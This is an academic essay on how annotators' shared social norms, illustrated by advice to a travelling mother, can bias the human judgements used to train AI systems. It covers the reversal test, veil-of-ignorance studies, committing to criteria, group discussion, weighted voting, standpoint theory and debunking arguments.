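One can also change the direction of a proposed reform rather than the person in a case. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, use this to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Customers chose from six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable supply and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that any one such study has other possible explanations, but think the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias.

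The reversal test applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If they think a decrease would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few possible levels can have this property, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one did. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask for an explanation, and suspect status quo bias if none is available.

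Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people expect that its effects on society would be bad, but hardly anyone thinks that society would benefit from lowering everyone's intelligence. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of defending the present level:

- Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
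- The cost of changing may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system.
- A change may risk losses much larger than the likely gains.
- Morality may give people no reason to create better-off people in place of those who would otherwise exist.

They argue that none of these succeeds for intelligence. But they don't think the test always favours change. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and clothes, vehicles and buildings would no longer fit, so the present average height is easy to defend.

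The double reversal test adds a story in which a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence just enough to compensate, and it seems clear that people should use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the higher level must be better, so there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no poison ever appears.

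The same reasoning can apply to a norm about parents. Suppose fathers in some country do 30% of the child care, and an annotator opposes a paternity leave scheme that would raise this to 40%. In the reversal test, the annotator has to say whether 20% would be better and, if not, why 30% is the right amount. For the double test, suppose longer working hours would reduce the share to 20%, the leave scheme would keep it at 30%, and the annotator approves of the scheme. Working hours later return to normal and the share starts rising towards 40%. If the annotator wouldn't abolish the scheme then, they seem to have a reason to introduce it now.

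That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the cost of setting up the intervention has already been paid when someone decides whether to keep it. Suppose the scheme costs 5 units to set up and nothing to run, preventing the fall to 20% is worth 8, and the rise to 40% is worth 3. It makes sense to pay 5 to prevent the fall, and to keep the scheme later when keeping it costs nothing, but not to pay 5 today for a gain of 3. The objection is weaker against the intelligence example, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is cheap.

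People who have experimented with a quantity can also answer the simple test easily. If a couple have tried more and less travel and settled on two nights a month, they chose that amount because it suits them. G. A. Cohen defended a different reason for resisting change, that people may value an existing good thing for itself and not want to exchange it for something slightly better. Bostrom and Ord restrict their test to judgements about consequences, so it doesn't directly address this view. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlook one way of meeting their demand for an explanation, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

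The test also doesn't help against someone whose norm implies that the status quo is wrong. An annotator who thinks fathers already do too much child care will say 20% would be better than 30%. Bostrom and Ord recognise a similar case. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so his view may pass the test.

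### Judging from behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own sex, wealth, talents or place in society, so that they can't choose principles that favour themselves. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this idea into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants.

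One experiment used the case in which pushing a person off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Participants in the veil condition first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of surviving, compared with one in six otherwise. They then gave their moral judgement of the ordinary case, and were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had skipped the exercise. The exercise also made people more likely to choose the more effective of two charities. In the charity experiment, as Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes it, $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or go to an American charity.

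Huang and colleagues tested whether impartiality caused the change, using a case in which a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined having a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, which gives each of the ten people equal weight. Others did a similar calculation with a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. The first group was more likely to want the car to save the pedestrians, so thinking about probabilities and other people's perspectives can't fully explain the effect.

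Researchers found a similar effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, in an experiment with 1,256 Americans. Participants judged whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old arrived first. The exercise raised approval of giving it to the younger patient from 53% to 61%. Among people aged 60 or over, who might have had a personal interest in the answer, it raised approval from about 33% to 62%, and age then no longer predicted participants' answers. This is good evidence that the exercise reduces self-serving bias, but weaker evidence that the resulting answer is right, since the older participants moved towards a view that also suits the young.

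Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, report an objection by Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and colleagues that a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian gives people a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. Martin and colleagues instead gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, and still found that more of them chose to save the larger number. In Bruno and colleagues' own studies, the veil's effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received information. This matters because, as Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, people's answers behind the veil are evidence for a moral view only if the veil is effective and robust.

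The veil doesn't favour one kind of principle. John Harsanyi thought people behind it would maximise average welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect whoever ends up worst off. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their experiments to support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. But they had asked participants to assume an equal chance of being each person affected and to pursue their own interests, which already favours saving the greater number. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person to stop a trolley could object that what people would choose for themselves under those odds is the wrong question.

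DeepMind researchers got a result closer to Rawls's prediction when they applied the veil to AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* follows Gabriel's suggestion of using the veil to choose principles for AI, instead of collecting judgements case by case. Participants chose between a principle of helping the worst-off members of a group and one of maximising the group's total for an AI assistant to follow. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), people who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off, in all five studies. They were also more likely to endorse their choice when they reflected on it later, although this alone doesn't make the choice more accurate.

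For the travelling mother, the annotator would imagine an equal chance of being the mother, the father or either of two children. Suppose the job is worth 6 units to the mother and nothing to the father, and the annotator believes that her absence would harm each child by 4 units. The average is (6 + 0 − 4 − 4)/4 = −0.5, so the annotator recommends that she refuse the job. If the actual harm to each child is only 1, the average is +1 and she should accept. The veil prevents the annotator from favouring their own position, but they had nothing to gain anyway. It doesn't change their belief about children, which the norm may well have produced.

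### Criteria that people adjust to fit their choice

People can hide a preference for one candidate by changing what they count as a good candidate. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little experience on the street. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had, though they didn't rate him as more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same record. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman.

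In a further experiment, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. This eliminated the discrimination, which suggests that adjusting the criteria had helped cause it. Unlike swaps and side-by-side comparison, commitment works without anyone having to guess which feature causes the bias. An annotator who has already decided how much weight to give the children's routine can't increase that weight after learning that the parent is a mother.

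The studies were small by current standards, and findings about sex bias in hiring don't always hold up. *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers involved, describes three larger, close replications of a different and very influential study in which scientists had shown bias against hiring women. All three found bias against men. A developer should therefore measure which way annotators lean before trying to correct them. Committing to criteria has an advantage here, because it should work against bias in either direction.

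A general commitment to merit is not enough to prevent bias. In experiments by Castilla and Benard (2010), people with managerial experience gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman when the company described itself as meritocratic. Likewise, an annotator following OpenAI's request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs could still decide that helpful advice is cautious for a mother and practical for a father. To prevent this, the criteria have to specify what counts and how much.

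Precise criteria can still contain the norm. *The merit of meritocracy* notes that judging by merit may favour dominant groups, because they tend to control how people are evaluated. Suppose annotators agree in advance that a child's main carer should refuse jobs with long trips. If 80 of 100 mothers and 20 of 100 fathers are main carers, then under this rule 80 of the mothers should refuse such jobs, but only 20 of the fathers. The rule still passes the swap test, because it treats a mother and a father in the same position alike. It may be a good rule if young children really do need their main carer every night, or it may be the old norm in neutral language, and applying it more consistently won't show which.

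Hiding information has similar limits. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's veil of ignorance and research into deliberate ignorance to argue for keeping biasing information from those who judge. A developer could remove the parent's sex from the message so that annotators couldn't respond to it directly. But they might guess it from other details, and they would lack it when it matters, as with breastfeeding. They would also still apply the rule about main carers.

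Criteria fixed in advance can also be too rigid. An annotator may agree to a list that covers income, the children's ages and the other parent's hours, and then read that one child has just come out of hospital. Sticking to the list would produce bad advice, but letting annotators change it freely would bring back the problem that Uhlmann and Cohen found. A reasonable compromise is to let annotators add a criterion if they also apply it to the cases they have already judged. Someone who adds "the child has been ill" for a mother would then have to reconsider the cases where they told a father with a sick child to take the job.

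## Discussion with other people

A developer could also let the annotators talk to one another. Suppose again that seven of the ten preferred the reply urging the travelling mother to refuse the job, and that the three who disagreed are mothers who have travelled for work. The three may not hold the norm about mothers, so they may notice an assumption that the others found too obvious to mention. They may know relevant facts, such as how a toddler behaves on the third night of a trip, or have a word for something the others have felt but never identified. They can also ask whether the seven would say the same to a father, and keep asking until they get an answer, whereas someone reflecting alone can easily drop an awkward question. People who apply Sidgwick's test of dissent learn that others disagree with them, and through discussion they can also learn why.

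Some philosophers think moral justification needs other people. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, reads Rawls's method as something a group does. Rawls described justification as argument addressed to people who disagree, and Cunningham infers that the judgements and principles should come from many people. This spreads the work and reduces the risk that the method merely makes one person's prejudices consistent. Cunningham's reading fits poorly with Rawls's remark that only the views of the reader and the author counted. Using a group also helps only if its members have different prejudices.

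### How a discussion group named sexual harassment

Carmita Wood left her office job at Cornell University after a professor repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She was embarrassed and had no accepted name for what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal. The authorities rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a consciousness-raising group, in which women compared experiences they usually kept private. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, and when they needed a name for the subject, someone suggested "sexual harassment".

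Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, calls the disadvantage Wood suffered hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when unequal power distorts a society's shared ways of understanding experience, so that some groups can't make sense of important parts of their own lives or explain them to others. Women had little influence in law, journalism and management, where people decide which problems are recognised. The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but he benefited from its absence. Critics say her account leaves out Black women, who brought several of the early harassment lawsuits.

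The group gave Wood evidence as well as a word. On her own, she could explain the professor's behaviour by his character or by something she had done. If only one woman in ten had met such behaviour, the chance that six women chosen at random had all met it would be about one in a million. But a feminist group is not a random sample, so its members' stories couldn't show how common harassment was. A 1980 US government survey of federal employees gave a better estimate. In it, 42% of the women reported unwanted sexual attention at work in the previous two years.

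Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, describes how people in the same social position can get from discomfort to a justified complaint. It starts with someone's "gut refusal" to accept a practice. This alone proves little, since a child also refuses to go to bed. The person then asks others in her position whether the trouble is peculiar to her, comes from one badly behaved individual, or happens to people in that position generally. The group tries out new concepts and proposes an explanation, then tests it against outside evidence, including social science, and revises it if necessary. They wait until then to claim that the practice is wrong and that others should help change it.

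The outside test is essential because the sense of having seen through an illusion is no better a guide than the intuition it replaces. Haslanger points out that opponents of vaccination and neo-Nazis also develop a new view of society that seems to them to reveal what others miss. Their claims fail because they contradict the evidence, even if the people making them never accept this.

The three mothers might find that people had warned each of them that her children would suffer, and that nobody had said this to their husbands. That would be good evidence that a norm about mothers exists and influences advice. The mothers would still need other evidence to show that their children were fine.

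### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino explains in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* why even careful inquirers need critics. Evidence supports a conclusion only given background assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such behaviour and do not merely accompany it. Researchers rarely state these assumptions because they take them for granted, and social values can enter through them. The annotators' reasoning also depends on background assumptions. "The children cried when their mother was away" is a reason to refuse the job only if the crying indicates real harm, and a reason to advise mothers differently from fathers only if children cope better with a father's absence than with a mother's.

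Longino proposes four conditions that a community must meet for criticism to be effective:

- **Venues.** People need recognised places in which to criticise one another's work.
- **Uptake.** They must respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it.
- **Public standards.** Critics and those they criticise need shared standards to appeal to, and these must be open to criticism too.
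- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Everyone's arguments deserve a hearing whatever their social status, although people who know more about a question may carry more weight on it.

Ordinary annotation meets hardly any of these. Annotators usually work alone, so the three mothers have nowhere to object and the seven have no objections to respond to. The developer writes the standard, and an annotator who thinks it unfair can often do little except break it or leave. A chat channel would provide a venue, but there would be no uptake unless the developer sometimes revised the instructions in response to what annotators wrote.

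Even a community that meets all four conditions can keep a shared bias. Longino writes that effective criticism removes assumptions peculiar to one member, but that nobody challenges the assumptions every member holds. Those may even gain credibility by surviving criticism. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which means surviving criticism from every perspective within a community, from broad justification, which includes perspectives outside it. Rolin (2021) quotes her view that effective criticism needs "a diversity of perspectives". Longino's example of the benefits of diversity is the study of primates, where feminist researchers since the 1970s have drawn attention to behaviour their colleagues had overlooked and made new connections between known facts.

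However, suitable outsiders may be hard to find, and they may not persuade anyone. On Longino's account, people who learn that an assumption lacks firm support need only hold it less confidently. They must give it up if it conflicts with evidence, values or other assumptions they accept. The seven annotators could therefore agree that their view of mothers comes from their upbringing and still keep that view.

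### Isaacs on dialogue and reproach

How the three mothers raise their objection may affect whether the others consider it. They could reproach the seven for sexism, which Calhoun thought reasonable even when people are not to blame, or they could try the dialogue that Isaacs preferred. Isaacs returned to the problem in *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011), where she considers whether widespread ignorance excuses people who take part in a wrongful practice, and how anyone can change the practice. She holds that individuals are responsible for their own part in what a group does, though not for the whole. On this view, an annotator would be responsible for a vote about one mother, but not for the norm.

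Dialogue is clearly better than reproach for finding errors, because the seven can reply and may mention something the three have missed, such as a child who needs medical care at night. People who expect blame also have a reason to hide what they think, which makes their assumptions hard to examine.

The two can work together, though. Haslanger describes a high school in Maryland where, in 2019, girls learned that boys had scored their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. After forty girls protested that this was inadequate, it held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion in which several girls spoke about harassment and abuse they had experienced. The boy responsible said afterwards that when such talk is normal, making a list "doesn't seem like such a terrible thing to do", and that things needed to change. He seems to have learned something from the discussion that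 he had not learned from the detention. But it took a protest to bring the discussion about, and he was speaking under considerable public pressure.

### When a majority is worth following

Discussion aims to make people's judgements better, but it also makes them less independent. A calculation that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows why both matter. If 11 people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that at least six are right is

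P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11.

| Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 92% |

As in the earlier example with 101 people, voting helps a group whose members are usually right and harms one whose members are usually wrong.

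Errors are often correlated, because a norm misleads many people on the same questions. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on the 80% of questions that no norm affects, but only 20% of the time on the 20% that a shared norm affects, which averages to 60% overall. A majority of 11 people is then right about 74% of the time overall, nearly as often as before, but only about 1% of the time on the questions that the norm affects. Adding more people can never raise the majority's overall accuracy above 80%. The group could therefore have a respectable overall accuracy and still get nearly every question about mothers wrong.

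Discussion can add another kind of correlation when people copy one another. Suppose that after a discussion, the 11 all follow one member on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest. If each is still right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 75% to about 68%. If the discussion also raises their individual accuracy to 70%, the majority is right about 81% of the time. Under these assumptions, the discussion is worthwhile only if it raises individual accuracy to at least a little over 65%.

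### Conformity, polarisation and deliberative polls

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show how strong the pressure to copy others can be. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several of Asch's assistants had all given the same wrong answer. People judging alone were almost always right, but participants repeated the group's error on about 37% of these trials. They did so about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. A single mother among ten annotators might therefore give in to the group when three mothers would not.

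People who already agree often become more extreme after discussing an issue. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop grouped high-school students by their level of racial prejudice. After discussing racial issues, the more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups became less so. In 2007 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported a similar experiment with 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. One explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for what they already think. The liberal and conservative groups moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so they can't all have been moving towards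 the truth.

This creates a difficulty for consciousness-raising. Haslanger recommends that members of a subordinate group first meet alone, so that more powerful people can't keep correcting them. Wood's group might never have found its concept if the professor had been in the room. But these meetings also bring together people who are likely to agree, so the later test against outside evidence has to correct any polarisation.

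Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, are designed to avoid these problems. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public and give participants balanced briefing papers. Moderators run small mixed groups, and experts from different sides answer questions. Participants fill in private questionnaires before and after, and don't have to reach a consensus. In a 2019 poll, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the policies that had divided them most. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found that the small groups did not regularly polarise or move towards the views of their more privileged members.

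The contrast with Colorado suggests that the composition of the group and the rules of discussion matter a great deal. We can't tell from it which part of the design helps, because organisers use all the parts together. A smaller gap between the parties also doesn't show that anyone's policy views are more accurate. There is better evidence that participants' factual knowledge improves, since they usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards.

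Discussion works best when someone who has found the right answer can prove it. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with a well-known logic puzzle about which cards a person must turn over to check a rule. 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Once one student saw why the popular answer was wrong, the others could check the reasoning. Annotators could also check research on how children cope with a parent's absence, but they couldn't check a claim about what mothers owe their children in the same way.

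### Annotators who discuss disputed items

Studies of annotation show the same difference between factual and moral questions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites MicroTalk, a method Ryan Drapeau and colleagues designed in 2016 for difficult questions that most online workers get wrong, so a majority vote can't help. Some workers had to justify their answers, and others then read an argument for the opposite answer and reconsidered. On a language task with known answers, this improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. The result is encouraging because a minority with good reasons could correct a majority, but the researchers could show this only because they knew the correct answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that comparisons of AI replies usually have no "true label", since people may legitimately prefer different replies.

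*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reports the most relevant recent study of a moral question. Six annotators labelled whether sentences from Twitter and Reddit were hostile or demeaning towards autistic people. Four were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and other differences in how people think. After each round, the annotators discussed the sentences they had disagreed on most, without seeing their agreement scores, and Rizvi's team revised the labels in response.

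Discussion changed some annotators' minds. One sentence described young children with autism as having an "atypical response" to other people's fear. The annotators first labelled it implicitly ableist, meaning that it expressed prejudice against disabled people indirectly. They changed the label to explicitly ableist after discussing the assumption that there is one normal kind of brain from which autistic people deviate, though some continued to regard such language as only implicitly ableist. As with the naming of sexual harassment, a new concept made an assumption visible. But someone could read "atypical" as merely reporting a statistical difference, and the study has no independent standard for deciding whether the second label was better.

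Agreement also rose from −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level. Discussion shouldn't get all the credit, because the labels and sentences also changed between rounds, and agreement improved considerably when the labels focused specifically on prejudice against autistic people. With only six annotators and no comparison group that worked without discussion, the study can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of these other changes.

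There were also signs of group pressure. Annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" when they worked together, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. Half of them had labelled certain sentences ableist but not specifically anti-autistic when working alone, but nobody used that category when they labelled the same sentences together. They may have persuaded one another that the distinction was unhelpful, or avoided a label that could make them look insensitive. Rizvi reports that individuals wanted finer categories while the group preferred only two, so the agreed labels may have left out some detail.

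Discussing the instructions before annotation starts can remove confusion. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 trial items to find gaps in the guidelines and answer annotators' questions. Five people then labelled each item independently, and some disagreements remained. The researchers attribute these to real differences on borderline cases, because all five annotators chose different labels only about 1% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement could therefore come from unclear instructions.

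Other projects don't try to resolve disagreements. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when AI models should apply a user's stored preferences, had three people label each item and kept only those on which all three agreed. This gives the test a clear answer key, but choosing training data this way would favour shared norms. If a developer picked three of the ten annotators at random for the travelling-mother question, all three would recommend refusal 29% of the time and all three would oppose it less than 1% of the time. The question would usually be discarded, and if it was kept, the answer would almost always be "refuse". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each annotator's label instead.

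*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* uses disagreement between AI models to decide where experts should improve the written instructions. This saves experts' time, but if all the models had learned the norm about mothers, they would agree and the question would never reach an expert.

Experiments in which people discuss which of two AI replies is better seem to be rare. A good one would have to distinguish whether discussion improves people's judgements or only brings them into agreement. Agreement scores can't do this, because they rise whether a group settles on the better reply or the worse one.

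A better measure would combine discussion with a swap test. Some groups would discuss a mother and others a father in the same circumstances, and members would vote privately before and after. A comparison group would think alone for the same length of time. Suppose the share recommending refusal rose from 70% to 85% for the mother and from 40% to 55% for the father after discussion. The groups discussing the mother would agree more than before, but the gap between mother and father would still be 30 points. If the gap shrank more than it did among people who thought alone, discussion would have reduced the double standard. The researchers would still need evidence about children to tell whether the advice had improved.

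### Whether marginalised people's judgements should count for more

Under Cameron's proposal to attend to marginalised voices, a developer might give the three mothers extra weight. Standpoint theory supports this because people whom a practice disadvantages see costs that others can overlook. They usually have to learn how more powerful people think, while powerful people have less need to learn how others live. Haslanger also cites Elizabeth Anderson's claim that power over others tends to make people less compassionate and more arrogant. Rizvi raises the practical worry that if most annotators were not autistic and were less sensitive to language that demeans autistic people, majority voting would favour their judgements over those of the autistic minority.

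The obvious objection is that oppression can also distort the judgement of the people it harms. Isaacs noted in *Feminism and Agency* (2002) that if a sexist upbringing damages women's capacity to act for themselves, as many feminists hold, it is hard to see how they could act effectively against sexism. The Deferential Wife knows her life better than her husband does, but she thinks it is as it should be. Haslanger accepts that a social position can give people detailed knowledge of a practice without any knowledge of what is wrong with it, and concludes that including a wider range of people in an inquiry is not enough.

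Standpoint theorists reply that people achieve a standpoint rather than having one by belonging to a group. Lobo's *Consciousness-Raising* quotes Sandra Bartky's remark that "to be a feminist, one has first to become one". Wood had experienced harassment before 1975, but she could explain it as part of a wider pattern only after working through it with other women. This reply explains why women can disagree about sexism and why some men can learn to recognise it.

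But the developer then needs to know who has achieved a standpoint. If the test is whether a mother rejects the traditional norm, the developer is just selecting annotators by their conclusions. A fairer test would be whether she reached her view by comparing her experience with that of people unlike her, considering other explanations and checking her claims against outside evidence. A mother who did all this and still recommended refusal would pass, and a father who had spent years at home with his children might too.

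The mathematics of voting helps to show when extra weight is justified. If people judge independently and the two answers start out equally likely, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A person who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of about 0.41, and one who is right 75% of the time gets about 1.10. Three mothers at 75% would have a combined weight of 3.30, compared with 2.84 for seven others at 60%, so the developer should side with the mothers, with about 61% confidence. If the mothers were also right only 60% of the time, the developer should side with the other seven, with about 84% confidence.

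The mothers might deserve extra weight even if they were no more accurate individually. If the seven were all repeating the same norm, their votes together might carry no more information than one vote. If everyone's accuracy were 60%, three independent judges who all disagreed with the seven would then outweigh them, and would be right about 69% of the time. But the mothers' votes may not be independent either, since all three have the same stake in the answer and, if they were friends, might have persuaded one another.

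Their advantage also depends on the question. Mothers who have travelled for work probably know more than most people about whether a reply sounds condescending to someone in their position. But each has seen only her own family, so the developer would learn more from a good study about how children in general cope. Experience alone can't settle how much any parent should give up for a career, although the mothers may know better than others what giving up a career is like. If the developer has promised annotators authority over such questions, in Coyne's sense, it would need to justify extra votes for the mothers on grounds of fairness, such as their having more at stake.

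In Haslanger's view, a complaint that a marginalised group has tested gives others a reason to reconsider the practice, but they must still weigh it against other reasons. A developer could follow this without numerical weights by asking the seven to answer the mothers' argument before everyone votes again in private.

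## Tracing a judgement to its social source

The seven annotators might answer the mothers' argument and still recommend refusal. One of the mothers could then say that the annotators think so only because they grew up in a town where mothers stayed at home. Her remark is about where they got their view, not about children or careers, so they could fairly ask why it matters.

### The debunking argument

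Philosophers call the argument behind her remark a debunking argument. For the norm about mothers, it has three steps:

1. The annotator recommends refusal because of a norm they learned while growing up.
2. The norm would have led them to recommend refusal whether or not refusal was better for this family.
3. So the fact that they recommend refusal is no evidence that refusal is better.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns they were given a pill designed to make them believe it. They should stop trusting the belief, because the pill would have worked equally well if Australia had no baobabs. But they haven't learned that the belief is false. One species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia, which the person would have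 to look up.

The example shows why debunking arguments need not commit the genetic fallacy of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, which is a common objection to them. Someone would commit this fallacy by arguing that refusal must be bad advice because a sexist norm recommends it. The third step only removes one source of support for refusal. An annotator who also has good evidence about the children can still recommend refusal on that basis, but one who has only a strong sense that refusal is right should become unsure.

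Either of the first two steps can fail. The norm may not be the whole explanation, since an annotator who has run a nursery for ten years might have given the same answer without it. Or the norm may have spread because it reflected something important. Children in a village may learn not to drink from a certain stream without learning that people who drank there fell ill. Their belief has a social source, but they would probably not hold it if the water were safe. The norm about mothers may once have been partly like this. Before safe bottle-feeding, a baby whose mother left for a week could be in danger. That reason doesn't apply to a five-year-old today, although people may still pass on the norm.

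### Strong objectivity and the double standard

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that the usual idea of objectivity gives people little reason to look for such causes. Like Longino, she thinks scientists who check one another's work miss the assumptions they all share. For example, a community that excludes all African Americans and all women is unlikely to notice racist and sexist assumptions that benefit its members.

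Harding's alternative is strong objectivity, which Cameron adopted as one of four values. It requires what Harding calls strong reflexivity, which means inquirers must explain the causes of their own beliefs as they would explain anyone else's. It applies to every stage of an inquiry, from choosing the problem to deciding when to stop, because widely shared beliefs influence them all. A developer would therefore have to examine more than the annotators' votes. They might ask why somebody wrote a test question about a travelling mother, and whether anyone would have written it about a father.

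Harding thinks the most critical version of this examination has to start from the lives of people the community has marginalised. Women's lives differ and their interests often conflict, so she doesn't think there is a typical woman's life to start from. She thinks men can carry out the examination too, and lists John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass among the men who produced feminist knowledge.

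Cameron gives the example of the double standard on promiscuity. A person who judges promiscuity more harshly in women might first check for a private motive, such as jealousy, and find none. Strong reflexivity also requires them to ask why so many people in their society share the intuition. The historian Keith Thomas argued in 1959 that the English double standard came from the idea that women were men's property. English divorce law contained the same double standard. Under an act of 1857, a husband could divorce his wife for adultery alone, but a wife also had to prove a further wrong, such as cruelty or desertion. Parliament did not remove this difference until 1923.

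If Thomas was right, the first two steps of the debunking argument are plausible here. Men who wanted to be certain that their heirs were their own had a motive to teach and enforce the double standard whether or not promiscuity was morally worse in women. The person should therefore stop counting the intuition as evidence and look for other support for the double standard. Women run the greater risk from an unplanned pregnancy, but a risk to oneself makes an act imprudent more than wrong, and contraception has reduced it. There seems to be little other support, so almost nothing offsets the intuition's dubious origin.

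### Arguments that debunk too much

The belief that men and women deserve the same treatment has social causes too. Contraception, women's paid work and feminist campaigns helped to spread it. If having a social cause were enough to discredit a judgement, it would discredit this one and nearly every other.

Harding accepts that true beliefs have social causes as much as false ones do, and criticises the assumption that only false beliefs need a social explanation. The second step of the argument therefore has to separate social causes that bear on whether a belief is true from those that don't. Contraception bears at least partly on whether men and women deserve the same treatment, because it removed one practical reason for judging women more strictly. Employers' demand for cheap labour, which also brought women into paid work, has no bearing on that question. Someone who believes in equality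 only because it suited employers has as much reason for doubt as someone who believes in the double standard because it suited husbands.

Evolutionary versions of the argument are harder to limit because natural selection has influenced everyone. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs hers at realists, who think that there are truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes. Realists can say that natural selection had no connection with these truths, but then people's values could match the truths only by luck. Or they can say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths. Street thinks that this is bad science, because a simpler explanation is that certain attitudes helped people to survive and have children, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

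*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) quotes Charles Darwin's earlier, similar suggestion that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Joyce concludes more generally that no moral belief is justified, because scientists can explain all moral beliefs without assuming that any are true.

If these arguments succeed, they discredit good judgements along with bad ones. The principle that parents have a strong reason to care for their young children did much better on Sidgwick's tests than the rule about mothers. But ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so even if parents had no duties. Natural selection therefore explains the sound principle at least as well as it explains the rule about mothers, so an annotator who accepted these arguments could not use them to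 tell the two apart.

Koon (2021) explains in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that Street's argument is meant to show that moral beliefs are unjustified if realism is true. Street rejects realism, so she does not conclude that all values are mistaken. She holds that truths about value depend on people's attitudes and on how well those attitudes hold up when judged against one another. Cameron thinks this view is compatible with intuitionism, which is a theory about how people know moral truths and can leave open what makes them true. Street's solution preserves moral knowledge, but it doesn't help much with bias, because the norm about mothers can fit well with other attitudes from the same upbringing.

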